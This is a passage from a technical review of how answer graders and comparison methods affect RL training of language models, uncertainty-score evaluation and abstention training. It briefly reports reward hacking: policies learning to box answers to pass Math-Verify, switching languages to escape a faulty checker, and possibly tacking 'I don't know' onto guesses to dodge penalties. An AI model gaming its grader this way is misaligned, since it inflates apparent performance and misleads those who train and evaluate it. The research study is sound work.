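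They also offer a proof that false rejections reduce how much each update changes the policy. The proof assumes that accuracy rises at every step but never doubles, and that the accuracy gap between a policy trained with correct rewards and one trained with false rejections is the same at consecutive steps. The second assumption needn't hold in a real run.

TinyV, their two-stage grader, has a small model recheck what the rules reject. These are the final scores after training on the same kind of questions:

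| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, about 95% of the gain in the average score comes from HardVerify-Math. The other three scores moved by about a point each, and the drop on AMC amounts to one question. Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from 250 questions on which the rules had rejected a correct answer, and they chose training questions with the same weakness. The result shows how much TinyV can help where rules fail most, but it would probably help less on a typical dataset.

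A language model graded the answers on HardVerify-Math, and TinyV learned from language models' verdicts. If these models are lenient in similar ways, part of the gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that such graders tend to accept. The other three benchmarks used rule-based grading, which avoids this problem but could understate a policy's progress if the policy had learned to write answers that the rules can't parse.

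TinyV's gains required only 6% more time per step. The version that wrote an analysis before giving its verdict led to similar accuracy, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.

Developers often avoid false rejections by training only on questions with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions from DeepscaleR and a checker that used only rules. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% when it trained with the same checker on questions whose answers were harder to check. In this experiment, removing the questions that caused grading errors hurt performance more than keeping them, at least on questions with hard-to-check answers.

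### Grading within the rule's verdict

TinyV still gives a reward of 0 or 1. Tao and colleagues wanted to distinguish between responses with the same verdict, so that a group that was entirely rejected could still teach the policy something. Their method, HERO, uses the score from the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, but never lets it overrule the rules. Let u be a response's position on a scale from the lowest score (0) to the highest (1) among the responses in its group with the same verdict. The reward is

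$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the rules accept the response}\\-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if they reject it}\end{cases}$$

With α and β at 0.05, accepted responses earn between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. A correct response that the rules reject can therefore earn more than other rejected responses, but it always earns less than an accepted one.

Despite its small range, the reward model alone determines what the policy learns from a group in which the rules reject every response. Suppose a group has four rejected responses, with rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These would be the same with α at 0.1, or at any smaller positive value, because the rewards and their standard deviation scale together.

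HERO also multiplies each reward by a weight that is larger for questions on which the reward model's scores vary more. All responses to a question share this weight, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards would cancel it. Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised scores by 1.2 points on benchmarks with easily checked answers and by 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math. Either they used a different form of GRPO or these gains are noise.

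They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 questions, after a short round of supervised training that brought its scores to 48.2% and 47.1%. The two numbers in each cell are the average on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and the average on two that rules grade poorly:

| Training questions | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
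| answers hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Training with rules alone on questions with hard-to-check answers left the policy slightly worse on the easily checked benchmarks than when it started. HERO avoided this, but it still did much better when trained on easily checked questions. That gain can't come mainly from repairing false rejections, because the researchers had picked questions whose answers the checker could read. More of it probably comes from groups in which every response had the same verdict.

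The label "hard to check" is also imprecise. To build that set, Tao and colleagues had a model answer each question and kept the questions where the checker rejected the answer. The checker presumably rejected some of those answers because they were wrong, and some of the reference answers may have been wrong too.

The reward model did badly as the only reward. On hard-to-check questions, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. On easily checked questions, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. Adding the two rewards was stable enough to train with but scored 3 to 6 points below HERO on the easily checked benchmarks. A reward model ten times as large made little difference.

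### Paying for the probability of the reference answer

All of these methods wait for the policy to write an answer and then decide whether it matches the reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, skip that decision. In their method, VeriFree, the policy π reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The program then discards the policy's own answer, puts the reference answer y* in its place, and calculates how likely the policy was to write it. That probability is the reward:

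$$R(z)=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

This is equal to the average reward under exact match. If the policy wrote many answers y after the same reasoning and earned 1 only for the exact reference, its average reward would be

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The two methods therefore have the same objective, but VeriFree replaces a random reward of 0 or 1 with its average, which makes the training signal less noisy. VeriFree also needs no second model in memory, and it calculates the probability in one pass through the policy, without generating new text.

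The update has two parts, both weighted by R(z). One makes the reasoning more likely, and the other makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. If the policy's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference is 6, the probability of 6 is low, so the second part gets little weight and the policy barely learns to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. Two earlier methods always gave the second part full weight.

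Since VeriFree's reward is the same as exact match on average, it also undervalues correct answers that differ from the stored one. Zhou and colleagues note that "8/5" and "1.6" can both be correct, yet only the stored form counts. Suppose the stored answer to who wrote *1984* is "George Orwell", and the policy has worked out the right person but would write "George Orwell" 20% of the time and "Eric Arthur Blair" 80% of the time. A perfect grader would give an average reward of 1, while VeriFree gives 0.2. Reasoning that leads to "Aldous Huxley" would get close to 0, so the better reasoning still gets a higher reward, but by a smaller margin. It would get a lower reward than weaker reasoning that ends in "George Orwell" 40% of the time and in a wrong name otherwise.

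The second part of the update gradually moves the policy toward the reference's wording, which should reduce this problem for answers with a standard form. It helps less with long answers that can be worded many ways. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided such answers by training on about 61,000 questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens.

On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree did about as well as training with a specialized verifier. Qwen3 models scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier at 1.7 billion parameters, 63.5% and 63.0% at 4 billion, and 67.2% and 65.9% at 8 billion. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so these scores don't show whether the trained models became worse at answering in their own words. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent reference answers helped VeriFree only slightly.

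Long references are also a problem because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a one-token reference scores 0.8 and a ten-token reference scores 0.11. RLPR, a similar method, uses the average token probability instead, which is 0.8 in both cases. Like token F1, this average can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris" and the policy puts nearly all its probability for the last word on "Madrid", the other five words can still have probabilities near 1, which makes the average about 0.83. Comparing responses within a group removes some of this inflation, because all the responses get credit for the same easy words.

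According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's reward separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of about 0.90 on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a trained model. They add that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. For example, RLPR's averaging doesn't help the answer "Eric Arthur Blair" when the reference is "George Orwell", because the reward depends only on the words in the reference.

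### Letting the majority set the answer

Some training runs have no reference answers. In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), the policy answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and the responses that match it earn the reward. The way answers are compared therefore affects both which answer becomes the reference and which responses match it.

Suppose ten responses contain "2/3" four times, "1/2" three times and "0.5" three times, and the correct answer is one half. A symbolic checker counts "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer, so one half becomes the reference with six votes. A string comparison counts them separately, so "2/3" becomes the reference with four. The four wrong responses are then rewarded and the six correct ones rejected, which trains the policy toward the wrong answer. If the reference had been a stored "1/2", the string comparison's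 only error would have been rejecting the three "0.5" responses.

Majority answers are often wrong even when the answers are grouped correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If only 10% of the responses give the majority answer and none of the responses is correct, the other 90% still correctly receive no reward.

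Despite the 92%, a small share of wrong rewards can supply all of the positive advantage on a question. When the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded response is wrong and any correct response is rejected, so J is negative for that question. If one response in ten is rewarded, its advantage under GRPO is +3, while each of the others gets −0.33.

Short runs on small sets of questions have nevertheless worked well. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though Gupta and Joshi warn that this model may have seen those problems before. Larger and longer runs tend to fail. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. As the policy becomes more consistent, more of its wrong answers match a wrong majority answer.

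A few outside checks can prevent this. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the questions stopped the collapse when the researchers chose those questions deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set predicts so little

Chen and colleagues found that Math-Verify gave the right verdict 86.7% of the time on the mathematics questions in their test set, while an xVerify model with 3 billion parameters did so 96.2% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify gave a gain of only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify.

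One reason is that a policy can learn to write answers its checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in boxes to pass Math-Verify, and Egashira and colleagues saw a policy switch languages to escape a faulty checker. Wrongly rejected answers all count as errors on a test set, but in training these rejections may disappear after a few hundred steps. Theory also predicts a modest gain from better grading. If the rules reject 10% of correct answers at random and accept no wrong ones, J is 0.9, and a perfect grader would speed up learning by only about a tenth.

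Accuracy does separate very poor judges from good ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The result appears to come from Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, where Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had exactly these accuracies. On that benchmark's balanced main set, 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62. If the errors had been random, the policy should still have improved, but more slowly. The weaker judges must therefore have made more harmful errors than random ones, or become less accurate as the policy changed.

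Math-Verify scored only 67% on the same set, yet it works as a reward for mathematics. A single accuracy threshold therefore can't apply to both rules and judges. A rule that fails on a question usually gives no reward, while a judge that accepts wrong answers rewards the policy for producing more of them.

A grader's error rate also depends on which wrong answers it is given. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated that AceMath-7B-RM accepts only 2% of wrong answers, but they made those answers by corrupting correct ones. Tao and colleagues tested the same reward model on real responses to HardVerify-Math. It accepted 18% of wrong answers there, at a cut-off where it rejected about the same share of correct answers as in El Mansouri's estimate. A policy in training produces different wrong answers again, and the reward affects which ones.

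Researchers are still uncertain how much accuracy reference-based graders lose during training. Gupta and Joshi call this loss a hypothesis because its main support is a test, involving no training, in which a reference-free grader did worse on stronger models' answers. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's responses at the start and end of each run, and reporting a trusted grader's reward alongside the training reward.

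## Uncertainty estimates re-scored under different comparisons

A policy in training adapts its answers to the grader, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the grader alone. Research on uncertainty scores allows a cleaner test because researchers can sample a model's answers once, save them, and repeat the analysis with a different way of comparing them. Any change in the result must then come from the comparison.

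Each analysis compares answers twice. A program compares the samples with each other to compute the uncertainty score, and a grader labels another answer right or wrong to test that score. That answer is usually the model's *greedy* answer, which it writes by always choosing the most likely next token. AUROC depends on both comparisons, and researchers can change either one without changing the other.

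A new comparison may change how good an uncertainty score looks, or which of several scores looks best. A change in rank matters more in practice because developers use ranks to choose a method.

### Comparing the samples differently

Hoche and colleagues saved 20 answers per question from six models with at most 8 billion parameters. Three of the models answered ordinary questions and three answered questions about images, each on three datasets, which gives 18 combinations. The researchers then computed several existing uncertainty scores twice, once with the usual way of comparing answers and once with the encoder they had trained to recognize equivalent answers. The table gives the average AUROC:

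| Uncertainty score | Usual comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy, discrete | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| semantic entropy, probability-weighted | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| entropy of the eigenvalues of cosine similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The usual comparison is entailment in the first four rows and a general-purpose encoder in the last. The best average rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Weighting the groups by probability instead of counting samples made almost no difference, but changing the comparison raised both versions of semantic entropy by more than 0.11. With the trained encoder, the three scores that use graded similarities are nearly tied. This supports the claim that the comparison limits these methods more than the formula does.

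To see why the usual comparisons do badly, Hoche and colleagues collected pairs of answers whose relationship they knew. These are the average similarities:

| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Usual comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical except for the key fact | no | 0.91 (general-purpose encoder) | 0.45 |
| different facts, same last four words | no | 0.87 (model's internal vectors) | 0.35 |
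| shortest and longest correct answers | yes | 0.29 (entailment) | 0.80 |
| full sentence and bare reference answer | yes | 0.27 (entailment) | 0.57 |

In the first row, for example, one answer names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and the other names Alfred Wallace. The third row pairs "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that adds the year of publication.

Hoche and colleagues say the figure is 0.29 because a short answer can't entail the extra detail in a long one, but this can't fully explain it. The figure averages the probability of entailment in both directions, so it would be at least 0.5 if the classifier always detected that the long answer entails the short one. The classifier must often fail to detect this entailment too, perhaps because a bare name isn't a statement.

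The last column somewhat favors the new encoder, because the pairs come from the same dataset and model as its training data, though from different questions. Even so, its averages for a changed fact (0.45) and for a bare reference answer (0.57) are both close to 0.5, the threshold it uses for grouping, so many individual pairs probably fall on the wrong side. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751, almost as much as replacing entailment did. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 to avoid tuning the method on its own test results.

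They also retrained the encoder without the questions. Average AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742, even though whether two answers are the same can depend on the question. Most questions in these datasets probably ask for a name, a date or an object, which usually means the same thing whatever the question.

The gains varied widely between datasets. On WebQuestions, entailment-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, and the encoder raised it to 0.72. On ADVQA, a set of difficult image questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, and kernel language entropy got slightly worse for two of the three models.

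Part of the large gain on some datasets may come from the prompt. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on answer length, whereas earlier work on semantic entropy asked for one brief sentence. For a version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, they measured an AUROC of 0.60 with entailment. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, asked for concise answers and measured 0.71 for semantic entropy on the same dataset. The two experiments also differ in other ways. But entailment has the most trouble with pairs of very different lengths, so the encoder's advantage would probably be smaller if all the answers were short.

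### Who graded the improvement

Llama-3.1-70B produced all the labels behind these AUROC figures by comparing each greedy answer with the reference. No people graded the answers. The encoder had learned from labels produced by Qwen2.5-32B, which followed the same instructions. Using two judges reduces the risk that the encoder scores well by copying one judge's mistakes, but both may still apply the same standard of correctness.

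Suppose a model's answers to "Who wrote *1984*?" alternate between "George Orwell, in 1948" and "George Orwell, in 1949", and both judges ignore the date because the reference doesn't include one. The encoder learns to treat the two answers as the same, so the model looks certain. The answer is labeled correct, so this certainty counts in the encoder's favor. An entailment test treats the answers as different, so the model looks uncertain about an answer labeled correct, which counts against entailment. If the grader rejected false additions, the comparison would favor entailment whenever the greedy answer gave the wrong year.

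The labels therefore probably favor the encoder somewhat. Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. Someone who only wants to know the author, for example, would agree with the judges.

Two further tests don't settle the matter. In one, Hoche and colleagues labeled each question by the majority verdict on its 20 samples instead of the verdict on the greedy answer. The gains grew slightly, but the same judge gave the verdicts. In the other, they changed the wrong answers used in training:

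| Training of the encoder | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 0.679 |
| pairs of correct answers only | 0.650 |
| plus answers to other questions | 0.705 |
| plus wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The encoder needs this skill, but the training data for it also reflects the judge's standards. A few hundred human labels would show how much of the gain depends on those standards.

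### Groupings compared with a person's

McCabe and colleagues tested groupings directly. They used 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then grouped the same answers by program and compared the results, using three measures:

- *Pair agreement* is the share of pairs on which the program and the person agree about whether two answers belong together.
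- The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* considers only pairs that at least one of them put together. It combines the share of the program's pairs that the person also made with the share of the person's pairs that the program found.
- *Normalized mutual information* measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| Grouping method | Pair agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
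|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked about entailment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| small entailment classifier | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| embeddings, distance limit 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

These figures cover the questions for which the person found more than one meaning. Each of the first three methods scores best on one measure, so the test doesn't show which method is best overall. It does confirm that the embedding method is sensitive to its threshold, since doubling the distance limit made the groups much worse.

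A pair agreement of 0.85 means that the program and the person disagree on 15% of pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so that would be about seven disagreements, though one misplaced answer can account for several of them.

Entailment does much better here than in the diagnostic tests by Hoche and colleagues. This is probably because the questions here call for answers of one or a few words, while Hoche and colleagues deliberately paired their shortest and longest answers. However, the test used a single annotator and a single model, so it provides little evidence about how groupings compare on longer answers.

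McCabe and colleagues also measured how far small samples understate entropy. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so they used probability-weighted semantic entropy from 100 samples as a substitute. They compared it with the discrete version from ten samples, for five models and four datasets. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average. The error was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. For Mistral-7B, the mean squared error there was 2.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4. That is large, because the highest possible entropy from ten samples is about 2.3. Adjusting for meanings that the sample had missed cut the mean squared error to 0.73.

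The 100-sample substitute uses the same entailment classifier, so this test can't detect bad grouping. If the classifier keeps splitting one answer into two, both estimates contain the extra groups. These splits raise the entropy estimate and small samples lower it, so an estimate from ten samples may be roughly right because the two errors cancel.

Adjusting the entropy for understatement improved error prediction, although AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and would not change if every entropy were understated by the same proportion. When McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods by how well they predicted errors, the adjusted entropy came fourth or fifth and the ordinary version came between seventh and last. Two estimates of the number of different meanings matched or beat the adjusted entropy, even though they ignore how often each meaning occurs. One of them, which adds up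 evidence from graded entailment probabilities, shared the top ranks with kernel language entropy.

### Labels that mostly measure length

Changing the correctness labels can have even larger effects than changing the grouping. Many papers on uncertainty have labeled answers with *ROUGE-L*, a measure from summarization research. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes an F1 score from its length. A common rule counts an answer as correct if this score is at least 0.3.

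An answer of n words that contains all r words of the reference answer in the right order scores 2r/(n + r), so it reaches the passing score of 0.3 only if n is at most 5.67 times r. For the reference answer "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50 and passes, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails. Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's answers longer than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

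Any uncertainty score that rises with length, such as one based on the total probability of the answer, will therefore seem to predict mistakes.

Santilli and colleagues applied seven graders to the same answers from four models on four datasets, then used the resulting labels to evaluate eight uncertainty methods. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. The clearest sign of a problem was that two baselines, which only counted the tokens or characters in an answer, were competitive when the grader measured word overlap or used embeddings but ranked last when the grader was a model judge.

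To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. A prompted judge and AlignScore, a model trained to decide whether one text supports another, agreed most with the human labels. The next best was a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall and requires every word of the reference. The ranking of uncertainty methods was more stable under these three graders. The recall version doesn't penalize length, but it accepts a response that lists several wrong answers along with the right one.

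At their usual thresholds, some of the other graders agreed with people no better than chance because they gave nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold also varied with the dataset and how wordy the model was, so a threshold that worked in one paper may fail in another.

Janiak and colleagues re-scored published uncertainty methods using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of ROUGE-L. They tested six methods with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, and the table shows the average AUROC for four of the methods. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words on average. EigenScore and effective rank measure how spread out the model's internal vectors are.

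| Uncertainty score | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

With ROUGE labels, effective rank comes first for Llama and EigenScore comes first for Mistral. With judge labels, semantic entropy comes first for both models. Effective rank and EigenScore correlate strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89), while semantic entropy correlates less strongly (0.44 and 0.63).

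The most quoted result is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. Neither percentage means much, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent ability to find mistakes. ROUGE labels don't always inflate the scores, since semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

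Random labeling errors can only pull AUROC toward 0.5. If the judge's labels are close to the truth, an uncertainty score that gets a higher AUROC with ROUGE's labels than with the judge's must benefit from ROUGE errors that correlate with the score, as the theory of shared bias predicts.

People graded 200 of Mistral's answers to check the judge. They considered 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong to be wrong, and 74% of those that the judge marked wrong. Each grader caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would do better on ordinary answers. The check shows that ROUGE's main fault here is marking correct answers wrong, which is consistent with extra words in long answers lowering their ROUGE scores.

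In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. On NQ-Open with ROUGE labels, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

Including five example answers in the prompt reduced the problem for Llama, whose answers then looked more like the reference answers. Its drop for effective rank shrank from 17% to 4%, while Mistral's shrank only from 21% to 16%.

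BERTScore, a newer automatic measure that compares word embeddings, agreed with the judge even less than ROUGE did. ROUGE's raw scores were fairly informative. For Llama, an answer the judge accepted scored higher than one it rejected about 88% of the time. Much of the error comes from applying one threshold to answers of very different lengths.

These results make it hard to compare figures from different papers. Liang and colleagues note in their survey of the field that papers often don't state their test of correctness, and that researchers compare results from different tests as if they measured the same thing.

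### Length can also be a real signal

Length's ability to predict errors isn't always an artifact of the labels. With judge labels and example answers in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues used the average length of ten samples as the uncertainty score and got an average AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake goes on to elaborate it. This is compatible with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranked last under judge labels, since the lowest-ranked method can still do better than guessing.

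Human labels also show an effect of length. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, studied RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the supplied documents don't support. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty methods they tested on that model. This is partly because the labeling rule counts a whole response as bad if it contains one unsupported statement, and a longer response has more chances to include one.

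Within groups of responses of similar length, token count was little better than guessing (0.54 to 0.57). Some uncertainty methods remained useful within these groups for Mistral-7B, but not for the Llama models. A correlation with length is therefore not enough to dismiss a method. A better test is whether the method outperforms answer length when both are scored against labels that people have checked.

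### Replacing one judge with another

Replacing ROUGE with a judge can change a ranking, and replacing one judge with another might too. Agnimo and colleagues tested this on three of their four datasets. Llama-3.1-70B had graded short factual answers, long texts about Wikipedia topics, and replies to questions about things that don't exist, where the model should say it knows of no such thing. They regraded the responses with a Qwen model and recomputed the results for the uncertainty methods.

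The judges agreed closely on the short answers and the questions about nonexistent things, and the results were similar with either judge. For the long texts, the judges checked each claim separately, and a formula combined the verdicts into a score for each text. The Qwen judge found fewer errors in these texts, but texts that scored well with one judge also tended to score well with the other, so the comparison of uncertainty methods stayed the same.

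The long texts show that when one judge is more lenient than another by about the same amount on every text, the scores shift together and the ranking of uncertainty methods stays the same. ROUGE is stricter with long answers than with short ones, which changes the ranking. Researchers who only want to rank uncertainty methods can therefore use a judge that is consistently somewhat too lenient, but the error rates they report for the model will be too low.

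Two judges can agree and both be wrong. The test also covered only three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which gave wrong answers to between 86% and 93% of the short factual questions graded. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to recognize, so two judges might disagree more about its answers.

In this study, the ranking of methods depended far more on the dataset than on the judge. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model and changed the dataset, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. A τ of 0.1 means that two rankings put a pair of methods in the same order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept the dataset and changed the model, τ was about 0.7 on the short answers and the long texts and 0.3 on the other two datasets. A developer who picks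 a method from a published ranking should first check whether the questions behind it resemble their own.

### Using one model to group and to grade

Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same language model groups the samples and grades the answers, its mistakes affect the uncertainty score and the correctness labels in the same way. Suppose a model treats "Eric Arthur Blair" and "George Orwell" as different people. If the samples use both names, the model puts them in separate groups, which raises the uncertainty score. If the greedy answer is "Eric Arthur Blair" and the reference answer is "George Orwell", the model also marks the greedy answer wrong. The evaluation then counts the high uncertainty as correctly predicting an error, although the answer was correct and the samples all named the same person.

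The opposite mistake is rewarded too. A model that can't tell the mutation KRAS G12C from KRAS G12D would merge the two answers and accept the wrong one, so the evaluation would record low uncertainty about an answer wrongly marked correct.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. With correct grouping, 40 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones have low uncertainty, and the rest have high uncertainty. Ten of the right answers with low uncertainty use an alias that the comparison model doesn't know, and their samples alternate between the alias and the usual name. The comparison model gives those ten high uncertainty when it groups and marks them wrong when it grades. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is:

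| Grouping | Correct labels | Labels from the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| by the comparison model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With correct labels, the faulty grouping lowers the score by 0.10. When the same model also supplies the labels, the correct grouping looks worse than the faulty one.

The faulty grouping's apparent advantage of 0.08 is as large as the gain Hoche and colleagues reported. But the example assumes that the judge rejects one correct answer in five, all because of the same gap in its knowledge. In the audit of SimpleQA, the judge wrongly rejected only 15 of 1,000 human answers. Santilli and colleagues also expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few errors. Shared mistakes alone are therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 0.08, although shared standards about extra detail could contribute more.

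It is easy to create this overlap by accident. McCabe and colleagues graded answers with GPT-4o-mini and also tried it for grouping. For their main experiments, they grouped answers with the small entailment classifier because it cost less and performed about as well, which also kept grading and grouping separate. Using different models removes the most direct link between the two, but models trained on similar text can still share gaps in their knowledge. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task or dataset.

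## Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can use an uncertainty score to decide which answers to discard. They can also train the model itself to reply "I don't know", but misjudging whether two answers are the same can then teach it to withhold an answer it could have given.

### Two ways to teach abstention

R-Tuning (2024) grades a model's own answers to sort the training questions into known and unknown, then fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to the unknown ones. Wei and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline in the TruthRL experiments, with the 256-sample labeling rule from the first section. Averaged over four question sets without retrieved documents, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61% to 11% and its correct answers from 23% to 10%.

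Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often on questions unlike those it trained on. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used R-Tuning to train Llama-3-8B on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on other Pararel questions, and from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, which the model hadn't trained on.

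TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If abstentions also earned −1, guessing would always be at least as good as abstaining. Llama-3.1-8B trained with that two-valued reward abstained on 0.2% of the questions in CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages, compared with 24% when trained with the three-valued reward. On the four question sets without documents, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL answered 19% of questions correctly, nearly twice as many as with R-Tuning, and 13% incorrectly, about the same as with R-Tuning.

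Under GRPO, the effect of an abstention depends on the other responses in its group. Pan and colleagues point out that the group's mean reward is the number of correct responses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group's size. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the grader rejects more responses in the group than it accepts.

Suppose eight responses to "Who wrote *1984*?" are "George Orwell" twice, "Eric Arthur Blair" three times, "Aldous Huxley" twice and "I don't know" once. A correct grader marks five right and two wrong, which gives the abstention an advantage of −0.44. A string match that rejects "Eric Arthur Blair" marks two right and five wrong, which changes the abstention's advantage to +0.44. Training then makes "I don't know" more likely on a question the model usually gets right.

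Pan and colleagues' own method, TIAR, would enlarge this error. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that the grader accepts. In the example, the abstention's advantage would be −0.87 if the grader's verdicts were correct and +0.87 if they came from the string match.

### Recognizing an abstention

These rewards also require the grader to tell an abstention from an answer. If it doesn't recognize "I have no idea" as an abstention, the reply gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If it treats any response containing "I don't know" as an abstention, a policy can add the phrase to its guesses and avoid the penalty when they are wrong.

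The simplest detector looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested one on 934 human-labeled responses and found a false-positive rate of 13.1%. They then added a rule based on length to catch responses that began with a refusal but answered anyway. This lowered the false-positive rate to 8.8%, and the improved detector classified 93.8% of responses correctly. The models were refusing to discuss a topic, such as rivers, so the error rates may differ for replies that admit ignorance.

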